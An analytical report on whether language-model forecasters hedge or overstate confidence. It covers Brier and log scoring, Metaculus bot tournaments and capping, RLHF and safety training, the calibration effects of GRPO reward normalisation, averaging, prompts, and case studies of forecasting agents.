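| Forecast | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Log score if right | Log score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.980 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.908 |

A forecaster who says 95% instead of 99% reduces her Brier penalty by 0.078 when she's wrong and increases it by 0.0024 when she's right. Under the log score, the reduction is 1.61 and the increase is 0.041. Saying 95% therefore improves her average Brier score if more than 3% of her 99% forecasts are wrong, and her average log score if more than 2.5% are.

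The two scores differ in how much they penalize a confident miss. One miss at 99% adds 0.0098 to the average Brier score over 100 questions and 0.046 to the average log score. At 99.9%, the Brier figure would barely change, while the log figure would rise to 0.069. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work on forecasting and scoring rules, recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. A system that often misreads questions should not give extremely low probabilities.

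### Do cautious models look better under the log score?

Cautious models might do better on the log score than on the Brier score, because the log score penalizes confident misses so heavily. When an unlikely event happens, a model that gave it 15% receives a much smaller log penalty than a crowd that gave it 1%.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) shows that the log score penalizes an error toward certainty more than an equal error toward uncertainty, while the Brier score penalizes both equally. If the evidence supports 95%, reports of 91% and 99% each add 0.0016 to the expected Brier penalty, but they add 0.011 and 0.041 to the expected log penalty. But this result depends on measuring errors in percentage points. Dividing the log odds of 95% by √3 adds 0.054 to the expected log penalty and multiplying them by √3 adds 0.063, so on that scale caution has only a slight advantage.

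In practice, a cautious model is usually compared with a bolder forecaster that may well be right. Suppose the model gives a 22% probability to events that the crowd puts at 2%. On average, the model gets the better Brier score if such events happen more than 12% of the time, and the better log score if they happen more than 8.7% of the time. Switching from the Brier score to the log score therefore turns a loss into a win only if the true frequency lies between those two figures, which would mean that the crowd was badly overconfident. If the crowd's 2% is right, the model does worse by 0.04 on the Brier score and by 0.18 on the log score. Those gaps are about a sixth and a quarter, respectively, of what a constant 50% forecast scores, so the model looks worse on the log score by this measure.

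Metaculus's contests between bots and professional forecasters use logarithmic scoring, so they offer a rough test of whether the log score protects cautious forecasters. In the third quarter of 2024, the professionals were more willing than the bots to go below 2% or above 90%, and the bots trailed by 11.3 points. According to Metaculus's *Q4 AI Benchmarking*, the best bot trailed by 8.9 points the following quarter, though that result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.079). The log score evidently didn't keep the more cautious bots from trailing, but the professionals may have known more.

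The spring 2026 contest is more favorable to the claim. Metaculus found the bots almost level with the professionals, 1.25 points behind, even though the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. Many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern would appear if the professionals forecast more boldly than the bots, because the bolder side would win a little on most questions and lose a lot on a few. Other explanations are possible, and a third of the questions weren't yes-or-no questions.

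### Capping in the bot tournaments

Some bot makers hedge by capping their forecasts at a maximum and minimum. Metaculus surveyed bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament and posted the results on 1 May 2026. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports that 39 developers replied, of whom 29 had won prizes. According to the synthesis that Metaculus published two weeks later, 38% of the winners capped their forecasts. Among winners, capping correlated with score (r = 0.48, p = 0.005), more strongly than any other practice that distinguished them. About 47% of the top 15 capped their forecasts, compared with 29% of the bottom half.

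Those percentages are about 7 of 15 bots and 4 of 14. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large almost half the time, so much of the correlation must come from the high scores of a few capped bots.

Metaculus suggests that capping works because one confident misreading "can erase a season of gains", while the reward for a correct extreme forecast is bounded. Another Metaculus measure, the baseline score, has the same asymmetry. According to Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, the best possible score is 100, the worst is −897, and a 50% forecast scores 0, so one worst-case miss cancels about nine perfect answers.

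Despite the asymmetry, a cap helps only if extreme forecasts are wrong more often than their stated probabilities imply. A calibrated forecaster who says 99.9% will be wrong once in a thousand times, and saying 99.9% still gives her the best expected score. "A season of gains" also looks too strong a description of the loss for the leading bots. The winner in spring 2026 gained about 19 points per question and 5,442 in all, so a 90-point mistake would have erased its gains from roughly five questions. For a bot in the middle of the table, with a total near zero, the same mistake could have erased the whole season's gains.

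The correlation between capping and better scores doesn't show that capping improved anyone's score. Developers careful enough to add a cap may also have checked their bots for bugs. Contests also create their own incentives, because coming first is a different goal from getting the best expected score.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a hidden coin toss that decides whether a long series of later flips is biased two to one toward heads or toward tails. Before any flips, the right forecast for each is 50%. A rival who assumes the bias is toward heads and gives heads a two-thirds chance every time has a worse expected log score, 0.752 per flip compared with 0.693, but will probably beat the calibrated forecaster if the bias is toward heads. If another rival assumes the bias is toward tails, the calibrated forecaster will almost never have the best score.

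A forecaster who is already well ahead has the opposite incentive. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that hedging can improve her chance of winning by making her score less variable, even though it lowers her expected score. If makers of strong bots capped their forecasts for this reason, capping would correlate with high scores even though it slightly reduced them.

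The link did not appear in the next survey. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, an analysis of the spring 2026 tournament, found a correlation of −0.03 (p = 0.853) between capping and average score across 41 bots. None of the 33 features tested was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Winners were again overrepresented, because they had to fill in the survey to receive their prizes and for others it was optional.

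The two correlations aren't exactly comparable, since the autumn one covered only winners and the spring one included other entrants. Both surveys are also too small to settle much. The rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.14 to 0.72 in autumn and −0.33 to 0.28 in spring, so a weak positive correlation of about 0.2 is compatible with both.

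## What training does to the spread of forecasts

Training a model to earn good Brier or log scores should teach it to stop hedging, because hedging worsens both. But developers train most chat models on other rewards, and Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training, one of the later stages, had taught their system to hedge. Little evidence supports this, and several studies of chat models suggest the opposite. Other researchers have since trained models directly on the outcomes of forecasting questions and found that a small change to the training formula can make the forecasts far more extreme.

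### The safety-training hypothesis

Halawi and colleagues offered this only as a conjecture and didn't describe how it would work, but the steps are fairly easy to reconstruct. Safety training and RLHF include requests about elections, illnesses and wars, and developers usually want balanced, non-committal answers on these subjects. An answer that confidently gives the wrong drug dose gets a much lower rating than one that recommends asking a doctor. Over many thousands of examples, the model develops a general tendency to avoid commitment. When somebody then asks for the probability that a minister will resign, this tendency leads the model to give 20% when its evidence supports 2%.

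Any of these steps could fail. A model can decline to say whether the minister deserves to lose her job and still give a 2% chance that she will. Raters may like confidence more than they dislike confident errors. A habit of writing cautiously also needn't make forecasts more moderate, since a model can write a paragraph of caveats and still forecast 2%.

Halawi and colleagues' own results allow a rough check. If safety training makes models cautious mainly on sensitive subjects, their system should have trailed the crowd most on politics, health and security. These are the test-set scores for eight topics:

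| Topic | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.075 |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Security and defense | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| Education and research | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Science and technology | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Politics and governance | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
| Health and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
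| Sport | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.004 |

The largest gap is on arts and recreation, a subject on which developers are unlikely to teach caution. The gaps on politics and health are below the overall gap of 0.030, while the gap on security is above it. Halawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from single topics, and the gaps also depend on how much news the system found. The table also doesn't rule out caution that has spread to every subject, because such caution needn't differ by topic.

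The results on health questions contain one hint of hedging. The system was on the right side of 50% more often than the crowd (93.8% of the time against 90.6%) but had a worse Brier score, which is the pattern hedging produces. However, the published standard errors imply only about 30 forecasts, so the difference in accuracy is roughly one forecast. The same pattern appeared on education and research questions, where safety training is a much less likely explanation, and the difference in accuracy was again about one forecast.

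### Confidence before and after the later stages of training

OpenAI published the best-known comparison in its GPT-4 technical report (2023). It tested the model on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, after pretraining and again after the later stages of training. It measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers, rose from an almost perfect 0.007 to 0.074. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) counts the GPT-4 report among the evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident, whereas training that taught general caution should make them less confident.

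Leng and colleagues studied the confidence that models state in their answers, which is closer to a forecast. They compared two open models before and after training on preferences, using everyday-knowledge questions from a test called CommonsenseQA. The models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Their ratings covered a fairly wide range before the training and were mostly high after it.

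To find out why, Leng and colleagues examined reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. They attached arbitrary confidence ratings to answers from a standard test set. Given two copies of the same answer, one rated between 0 and 3 and the other between 7 and 10, the reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even when the test set marked that answer as the worse of a pair. When the better answer carried a low rating and the worse answer a high one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without ratings.

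This fits poorly with the safety-training hypothesis, which assumes that confident errors are penalized, but it is only indirect evidence about human raters. Leng and colleagues note that preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so the reward models must have generalized from something else, perhaps the assured tone of answers that people liked.

Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their results only partly support this. They trained Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm, and tested it on six sets of questions, with and without written reasoning. ECE fell in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in five of six comparisons on three of the sets, but never by more than 0.014.

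A model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time if its accuracy rises faster than its confidence. When answering directly, Llama3-8B got 72% of the CommonsenseQA questions right before RLHF and 76% afterwards. If it was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence was about 93% before and 94% after. So RLHF probably had only a small effect on the model's already high confidence, and these figures give no evidence that it made the model less confident.

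The training behind reasoning models doesn't obviously make them cautious either. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident wrong answer scores the same as a cautious one, so such training can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves.

### Why quiz confidence may not carry over to forecasts

Confidence in a quiz answer is the probability that the model's own answer is right, so a low rating means the model is probably wrong. A forecast is the probability of an event that somebody else has named, and a forecast of 2% is a very confident claim that the event won't happen. A reward model that gives higher scores to higher confidence ratings might therefore score a forecast of 98% above one of 80%, and also 20% above 2%. The resulting forecasts would look overconfident at the high end of the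 scale and hedged at the low end, and they could lean toward Yes.

OpenAI's measurement is even further from a forecast, because it concerns the probabilities of the letters the model might output next. Suppose a model answers "20%" nearly every time it is asked a particular question. Its output is very predictable, and in that sense confident, but if the evidence supports 2%, the model is still hedging. Training that sharpens the distribution over possible outputs can just as easily make a model settle on a moderate number as on an extreme one.

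Quiz questions and forecasts also differ in their source of uncertainty. Quiz questions have settled answers that often appear in the pretraining text, so a knowledgeable model can justifiably be close to 100% confident on most of them. The outcomes of next month's elections are not yet settled, so nobody can justifiably be that confident about most of them. A model that has learned to state facts confidently may have learned nothing about how far to move from a base rate when three news articles support the same outcome.

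Finally, raters can't look up the outcome of a future event as they can a quiz answer, so they can judge a forecast only by how reasonable it sounds. Someone comparing 80% with 97% for a rocket launch may well think 80% is more sensible, and may be wrong. Raters could therefore reward moderation in forecasts even if they reward confidence about facts they can check. This is probably the best argument left for the hypothesis.

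### An experiment that would test it directly

No published study seems to have run the obvious test, which is to give the same forecasting questions to one model before and after safety training. The closest studies use quiz questions. For example, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in three conditions: the pretrained model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with the usual chat formatting. Comparing the three can separate the effect of the training from the effect of the format.

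A forecasting version would need one more comparison to isolate the effect of safety training, because released models have usually had instruction tuning, RLHF and safety training together. A developer could train two copies of a single instruction-tuned model, one with safety examples and the other with the same number of ordinary requests. Both copies would forecast the same questions, about events after the end of their training data, using the same fixed set of articles. Asking each question in a negated form as well would show whether either copy leans toward Yes or No.

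Comparing the two copies' forecasts on identical inputs would show immediately whether the safety-trained copy gives more moderate numbers. Telling whether any extra moderation is hedging or an improvement would require the outcomes. If it's hedging, the safety-trained copy should have a calibration slope above 1 and higher than the other copy's. If the hedging began with sensitive subjects, the difference between the copies should be larger for wars and elections than for football.

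A cheaper experiment would adapt Leng and colleagues' method. Researchers could write a rationale with decisive evidence against an event, make three copies that end with forecasts of 2%, 20% and 50%, and see which copy the reward models score highest. A top score for the 20% copy would support the hypothesis, and a top score for the 2% copy would be strong evidence against it.

### Training on resolved questions

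Researchers can change how chat models forecast without knowing why the models hedge. They can have a model forecast already resolved questions from older news and reward it with a proper scoring rule. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* with a small, 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

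Researchers collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they chose a random date between its opening and scheduled close, and included news headlines from before that date in the prompt. They trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order, because repeated passes taught it the answers. The reward was the negative Brier score. They then tested the model on 1,265 later questions.

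After training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm widely used for reasoning models, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with French President Emmanuel Macron. The model wrote that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then answered 0.000. On another question, it wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". In both cases the number was more extreme than the reasoning behind it, which is the reverse of hedging.

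Turtel and colleagues then removed the algorithm's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. The share of forecasts in the outer tenths fell to 7.9%, but some answers now switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. In another run, they added about 100,000 automatically generated training questions, as well as penalties for foreign-language text, nonsense and missing explanations. The share in the outer tenths was then 13.1%. None of the penalties applied to the probabilities themselves, so the rise may be due to the extra questions.

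The correct share depends on how many of the questions the headlines had nearly settled, so none of these shares is right or wrong in itself. The calibration figures are more informative. The original model had an ECE of 0.089 and a Brier score of 0.215. Training with the modified algorithm on the larger set of questions lowered these to 0.054 and 0.192. Turtel and colleagues don't give a calibration slope, however, so some of the remaining error could be due to hedging.

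### How dividing by the standard deviation creates overconfidence

In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question (four, in Turtel and colleagues' runs), and a program gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The division keeps updates similar in size across questions, which helps stabilize training.

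Training harms forecasts when the outcome depends partly on luck. For example, the evidence might support a forecast of 80%, and the model might write two answers, 80% and 95%.

| | Event happens (80% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for answering 80% | −0.040 | −0.640 | −0.160 |
| Reward for answering 95% | −0.003 | −0.903 | −0.183 |
| Advantage of 95%, without the division | +0.019 | −0.131 | −0.011 |
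| Advantage of 95%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The Brier score favors the honest answer, and so does training without the division. An answer of 95% beats the honest one four times out of five, but by so little that its one large loss outweighs the wins. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference, so every win and every loss counts the same. The bolder answer then comes out ahead on average, as 99% would against 95%. The reward now resembles the improper rule from the beginning of this report, which rewarded exaggeration.

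Turtel and colleagues give much the same explanation. They say the division hides how large the penalty for a rare miss is compared with the small gain from a correct bold forecast.

Larger groups have the same problem. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that dividing by the standard deviation gives different weights to the two possible outcomes. If the answers in a group are all close to 80%, their Brier rewards vary about four times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does. The division therefore cuts the weight of failures, relative to successes, to about a quarter of what it should be. True odds of 4 to 1 then act on the model like odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Once the answers reach 94%, the same true odds act like 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

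For tightly clustered answers to a yes-or-no question, this gives a simple rule:

log odds of the training target = log odds the evidence supports + log odds of the model's current answers

The same rule applies to a log-score reward. Under this rule, forecasts have no stable value short of certainty unless the evidence supports exactly 50%. If a hedging model's answers start at 50%, their log odds are zero, so the target is correct at first. Training then moves the answers to the right value and past it. Bereket and Leskovec found almost no distortion when answers were still spread evenly over the whole scale, so the distortion starts as the model settles on a number.

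A simulation confirmed the effect, using 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, and 99 permitted answers from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, forecasts were 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it, with an ECE of 0.239. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002. Accuracy, which depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, was 75% in both cases.

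In a second experiment they trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of biology experiments, such as whether suppressing a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. With the division, the model's reward on held-out questions began to fall early in training, even though training was meant to raise it. PPO, the algorithm that Leng and colleagues used for RLHF, produced well-calibrated models in both experiments. So reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to extreme forecasts if the reward is a proper score and the algorithm doesn't distort it.

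### Later forecasters trained on outcomes

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched for its own news. They trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events and tested it on 230 later ones, many with several possible outcomes. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2.

With the log score as the reward, the version trained with the division had a Brier score of 0.779 and a log score of 2.13, compared with 0.687 and 1.54 for the version without it. Before this training, GLM-4.5-Air had a Brier score of 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made it worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Almost all the damage was to calibration, and Ye and colleagues describe it as excessive sharpening. The prompt included a warning that both overconfidence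 and reflexive hedging would lose the model points, but this evidently did not make up for the distorted reward.

With more than two possible outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that the division can make a forecast overconfident, flatten it, or shift probability from one option to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. Proper scores reward probability estimation and not raw confidence, but standard GRPO can undo this. A recent survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), oversimplifies by saying that the scores still reward probability estimation when optimized through GRPO or a similar algorithm.

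An earlier method had a similar weakness. Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, trained models on pairs of their own forecasts, labeling the one closer to the outcome as better. The labels didn't show how much closer it was, so this method too should favor extreme forecasts. For Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, the share of forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 21% to 35.7%. The share that missed by more than about 71 points also rose, from 7.3% to 8.9%. Together, these increases suggest that the forecasts became more extreme. A control model trained with shuffled labels showed no such change.

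Phi-4's average Brier score nevertheless improved from 0.221 to 0.200. If the original forecasts were too moderate, moving them closer to 0 or 1 could have produced this gain without any new skill. But training may also have made the model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the average scores can't show how much each effect contributed.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that training a small Qwen model to search for evidence and forecast improved its calibration. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it fell by a similar proportion when the model could see the market price and when it couldn't search. Both hedging and overconfidence raise ECE, so the drop could mean that the forecasts moved toward the extremes or toward 50%.

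Ye and colleagues came closer to isolating how a model uses its evidence. They saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air had found before and after its forecasting training (without the division), and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. With the same articles, the trained version beat the original by about 0.06 on their Brier scale. Replacing the original's articles with the trained version's improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the gain came from turning evidence into probabilities better, and any hedging by the original model would occur at that step.

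The original GLM-4.5-Air may have been too confident, rather than too cautious, when it had no articles. It scored 0.801 on the questions alone, worse than the 0.771 it would have scored by splitting the probability equally among the options. Sound forecasts shaded toward an equal split should still beat the equal split on average, so hedging alone would not explain this result. The difference is small enough to be chance.

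## Causes that do not depend on training

A system's forecasts can be too moderate even if its training did not make it cautious. The system may lack information, average several sound forecasts into one that is too moderate, follow a prompt instruction to be cautious, or give a final probability more moderate than its own reasoning supports. Researchers can test for each of these causes separately, though few have.

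### Missing information

A model that hasn't seen the decisive article should give a moderate forecast. If missing information fully explains the moderate forecasts, the model's forecasts will be calibrated, and the moderate ones will cluster on questions where the search found little. Adding the missing article should then move those forecasts sharply. A model trained to hedge would still give moderate forecasts with the article in its prompt.

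Good retrieval makes a large difference. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a small model trained for forecasting was right 86% to 94% of the time when the retrieved articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. But a shortage of articles doesn't seem to have been the Berkeley system's main problem, because on the test set its gap to the crowd was no narrower on questions with at least five relevant articles.

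A failed search also can't explain the model's 20% forecast on Kevin McCarthy's resignation, which the crowd put at 1%. The model had that day's news but seems to have overlooked the deadline. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next 30 days, spread evenly over the period. If it hasn't happened by the last morning, the chance has fallen to about 0.7%, so a forecast of 20% that was good at the start of the period is now much too high, and 1% is close to right.

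The prompt templates that Halawi and colleagues published suggest how this could have happened. The template with the list of reasoning steps gives the question's opening date as today's date. The template for the specially trained GPT-4, which produced the McCarthy forecast, gives the date of the simulated forecast as both today's date and the closing date. These may be misprints. If they aren't, every prompt to ordinary GPT-4 would have indicated that the question had just opened, and every prompt to the specially trained version would have indicated that the question was closing that day, even if it had two months left. The McCarthy question really was about to close, but the specially trained version would have had little reason to give weight to a notice that appeared on every question.

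If a model does not account for the date, its forecasts would improve slowly near resolution, which is the pattern Halawi and colleagues attributed to hedging. This would do little harm to forecasts made when a question has just opened, whereas a trained habit should also affect early forecasts if the evidence is already strong. One test is to keep the articles fixed and vary the deadline. If the forecasts for "by tonight" and "by the end of next month" are about the same, the model is not accounting for the time left. A model that hedges but does account for it would give a lower number for tonight, though still too high. A simpler test is to rerun the McCarthy question with a sentence stating that only hours remained. A drop to 2% would suggest that the model had not accounted for the date, while an answer of 15% would suggest a trained habit.

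### Averaging

The average of several forecasts can be underconfident even when none of the forecasters hedges. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two forecasters each get one clue about every event. Each clue is correct 80% of the time, independently of the other. Each forecaster says 80% when their clue points to Yes and 20% when it points to No, so both are perfectly calibrated.

| Forecasts | Share of questions | Mean | Events that happen |
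|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

One clue pointing to Yes makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Two such clues make them 16 to 1, or 94%, but if two forecasters each see one of the clues, the average of their forecasts is still 80%. The averaged record has a calibration slope of exactly 2, much like Forecaster A's record at the beginning of this report. Averaging still improves the expected Brier score, from 0.160 for each forecaster alone to 0.131 for their mean. Someone who had seen both clues would have 0.118.

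An alternative is to average the log odds and convert the result back to a probability. Suppose three forecasters start at 50% on the Starship launch and each reads a different article. If the articles are independent evidence, the right way to pool the forecasts is to add their log odds.

| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Mean of log odds | All evidence pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | 98.5% |
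| 67%, 80%, 95% | 81% | 84% | 99.3% |
| 50%, 50%, 99% | 66% | 82% | 99% |

In the last row, two forecasters learned nothing and one learned almost everything. The mean of log odds gives more weight to the informed forecaster, but it is still too moderate because it divides the total evidence by three. If all three had based their forecasts on the same article, adding their log odds would count that article three times, and an average would be about right. The correction, usually made by extremizing, should therefore be smaller when the forecasters share more evidence.

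The choice of method matters most near 0% and 100%. If five forecasts are 1% and a sixth is 20%, the mean of the probabilities is 4.2% and the mean of the log odds corresponds to 1.7%. With one forecast of 20% among six, the ordinary mean can't fall below 3.3% even if the other five are zero. (The log odds method has the opposite weakness, since a single forecast of exactly 0% forces the result to 0%.)

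A reader who asked Halawi and colleagues about extremizing suspected that the system's trimmed mean caused at least part of its underconfidence. Giving less weight to an outlier could reduce the influence of the one forecast based on a correct reading of the evidence. For example, if the six forecasts are 1%, 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 25%, trimming raises the result from the ordinary mean of 16.8% to 18.4%. But if the forecasts are 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 20%, trimming lowers the result from 4.8% to 3.3%. When most forecasts are close to 0%, an outlier can only be far above them, so trimming tends to make the final forecast more extreme. The objection therefore applies more to averaging in general than to trimming.

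The group's comparison suggests that averaging made little difference. On the validation set, the Brier score was 0.1656 for the ordinary mean, 0.1651 for the median, 0.1655 for the geometric mean and 0.1649 for the trimmed mean. The six separate forecasts scored 0.1676 on average. The average Brier score of a set of forecasts equals the score of their mean plus their average squared distance from that mean. That squared distance was 0.0020, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 4.5 percentage points.

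With forecasts this close together, averaging can't often have turned a confident answer into a moderate one. There could have been a few exceptions, because disagreements of 20 points on one question in twenty would give the same figure. The similarity isn't surprising, since all six forecasts came from versions of GPT-4. The McCarthy forecast of 20% was a single response, before any averaging.

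Averaging could matter more for agents that do their own research on each run, since different runs may find different articles. FutureSearch, a company that develops forecasting agents, reports in its *btf2 dataset release* that the simplest ingredient of its best forecaster is running the same agent more than once and averaging the answers. Underconfidence in such a forecaster would be little evidence about the model inside it. To tell whether the underconfidence comes from the averaging or the model, researchers need the forecasts from single runs. If those are calibrated and only the average is underconfident, the model isn't hedging.

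Averaging can also make crowd forecasts too moderate, even when the people in the crowd are well informed. Good Judgment Open, for example, averages the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts. A model that matches such a crowd may still be hedging.

### Prompts that ask for caution

A model might also hedge because it was prompted to be cautious. If so, removing the cautious wording should make its forecasts more extreme. A trained habit would still appear under a neutral prompt.

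Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison as part of a larger study, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*. They gave 100 questions to four chat models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the control prompt, they asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. They added to or changed this prompt to make 37 others, one of which included an instruction to be cautious of overconfidence and consider the uncertainties carefully.

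| Prompt | Average distance from 50%, in points | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – |
| Warning about overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Warning about anchoring | 11.9 | +0.001 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

The warning about overconfidence didn't make the forecasts more moderate and, if anything, moved them very slightly toward the extremes. It had no measurable effect on accuracy (adjusted p = 0.997). The change in Brier score from one forecast to the next also varied less under this warning than under any other prompt, so the warning seems to have had little effect on the models. The warning about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number, had an effect closer to what one would expect from a cautious instruction, but it shifted the forecasts by only 1.5 points.

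Prompts can evidently change how extreme forecasts are. Asking for Bayesian reasoning (updating an initial probability in the light of evidence) moved the forecasts furthest from 50% and made them significantly less accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also moved them away from 50% and may have made them more accurate, although that gain wasn't significant in the main analysis.

The models had no news articles, so these results can't rule out prompts as a cause of hedging when the evidence is decisive. Some questions asked whether a temperature, an interest rate or a share price would be higher a week later, which is often close to a coin toss. Forecasts were closer to 50% on questions from the economic and financial sources than on those from Metaculus or Polymarket, as we would expect if the models lacked information. A warning against overconfidence can't move a forecast of 55%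 much closer to 50%, but it might do more harm to a forecast that would otherwise have been 2%.

The Berkeley prompt included such an instruction. After making its first estimate, GPT-4 was to consider whether the number was "excessively confident or not confident enough" and whether it had overlooked anything, such as the base rate. The cautious remarks in the McCarthy answer use nearly the same words. The specially trained GPT-4 that wrote that answer didn't receive the instruction, but it had learned from answers by other models that did. The caution may therefore have become a trained habit that would persist even if the instruction were removed from the prompt.

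We don't know whether those remarks changed the forecast, because the model's first estimate was only the word "low". In their second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested a lightly adapted version of the Berkeley prompt on six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Forecasts made with the prompt had a Brier score 0.003 worse than the control's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the Brier score measures accuracy, and a prompt could make forecasts more moderate on some questions without changing the average score much.

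### Retreat from the model's own reasoning

A model sometimes seems to work out the answer and then assign it too little probability. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes cases from FutureSearch's benchmark Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2). *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that BTF-2 contains 1,417 yes-or-no questions asked between 18 and 28 October 2025. Expert human forecasters audited 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents in FutureSearch's experiments typically make 10 to 20 calls to search and reading tools before they answer, according to *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*.

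One question was whether voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York City's mayoral election in November 2025. The agent found that the primary had drawn 1.1 million, and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many ballots as primaries. Multiplying the two gave 1.34 million, just above the threshold. The agent wrote this down, called the ratio "unstable across cycles", and forecast a 25% chance of passing the threshold. More than 2 million people voted. Schwarz thinks the agent "chickened out" of a conclusion it had correctly reached.

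But the calculation did not strongly support Yes. With 1.1 million primary ballots, the general election would pass 1.3 million if the ratio of general election ballots to primary ballots was above 1.18, and the agent estimated 1.22. The chance of passing 1.3 million is about 65% if the ratio typically varies by 0.1 in either direction, and about 58% if it varies by 0.2. The agent was also right that the ratio is unstable, since the true figure was above 1.8.

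Doubt about the ratio is a reason to move the forecast from 65% toward 50%, but not to lower it to 25%. Hedging as defined here can't move a forecast past 50%, so something else must have made the agent think high turnout was unlikely.

Two other cases resemble this one:

| Question | What the agent had noted | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the UN Security Council adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto by 31 December? | The US could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, as it had before, and Russia publicly supported the plan | 8% | The Council adopted one on 17 November, by 13 votes to 0 with 2 abstentions |
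| Would the US or Venezuela confirm direct contact between the two governments by 31 December? | The US had cut off diplomacy on 6 October, but escalation could create pressure to talk | 10% | Trump called Maduro on 21 November |

Forecasts of 8%, 10% and 25% fit status-quo bias better than hedging. If an agent had estimated that a resolution was likely and then hedged, it would have forecast 60%, not 8%. Schwarz compares the pattern to an old saying among forecasters, that "things don't happen". FutureSearch also reports that agents tend to treat public statements as settled positions. This tendency would explain the Venezuela forecast without hedging, because the agent would have given too much weight to the break in diplomacy.

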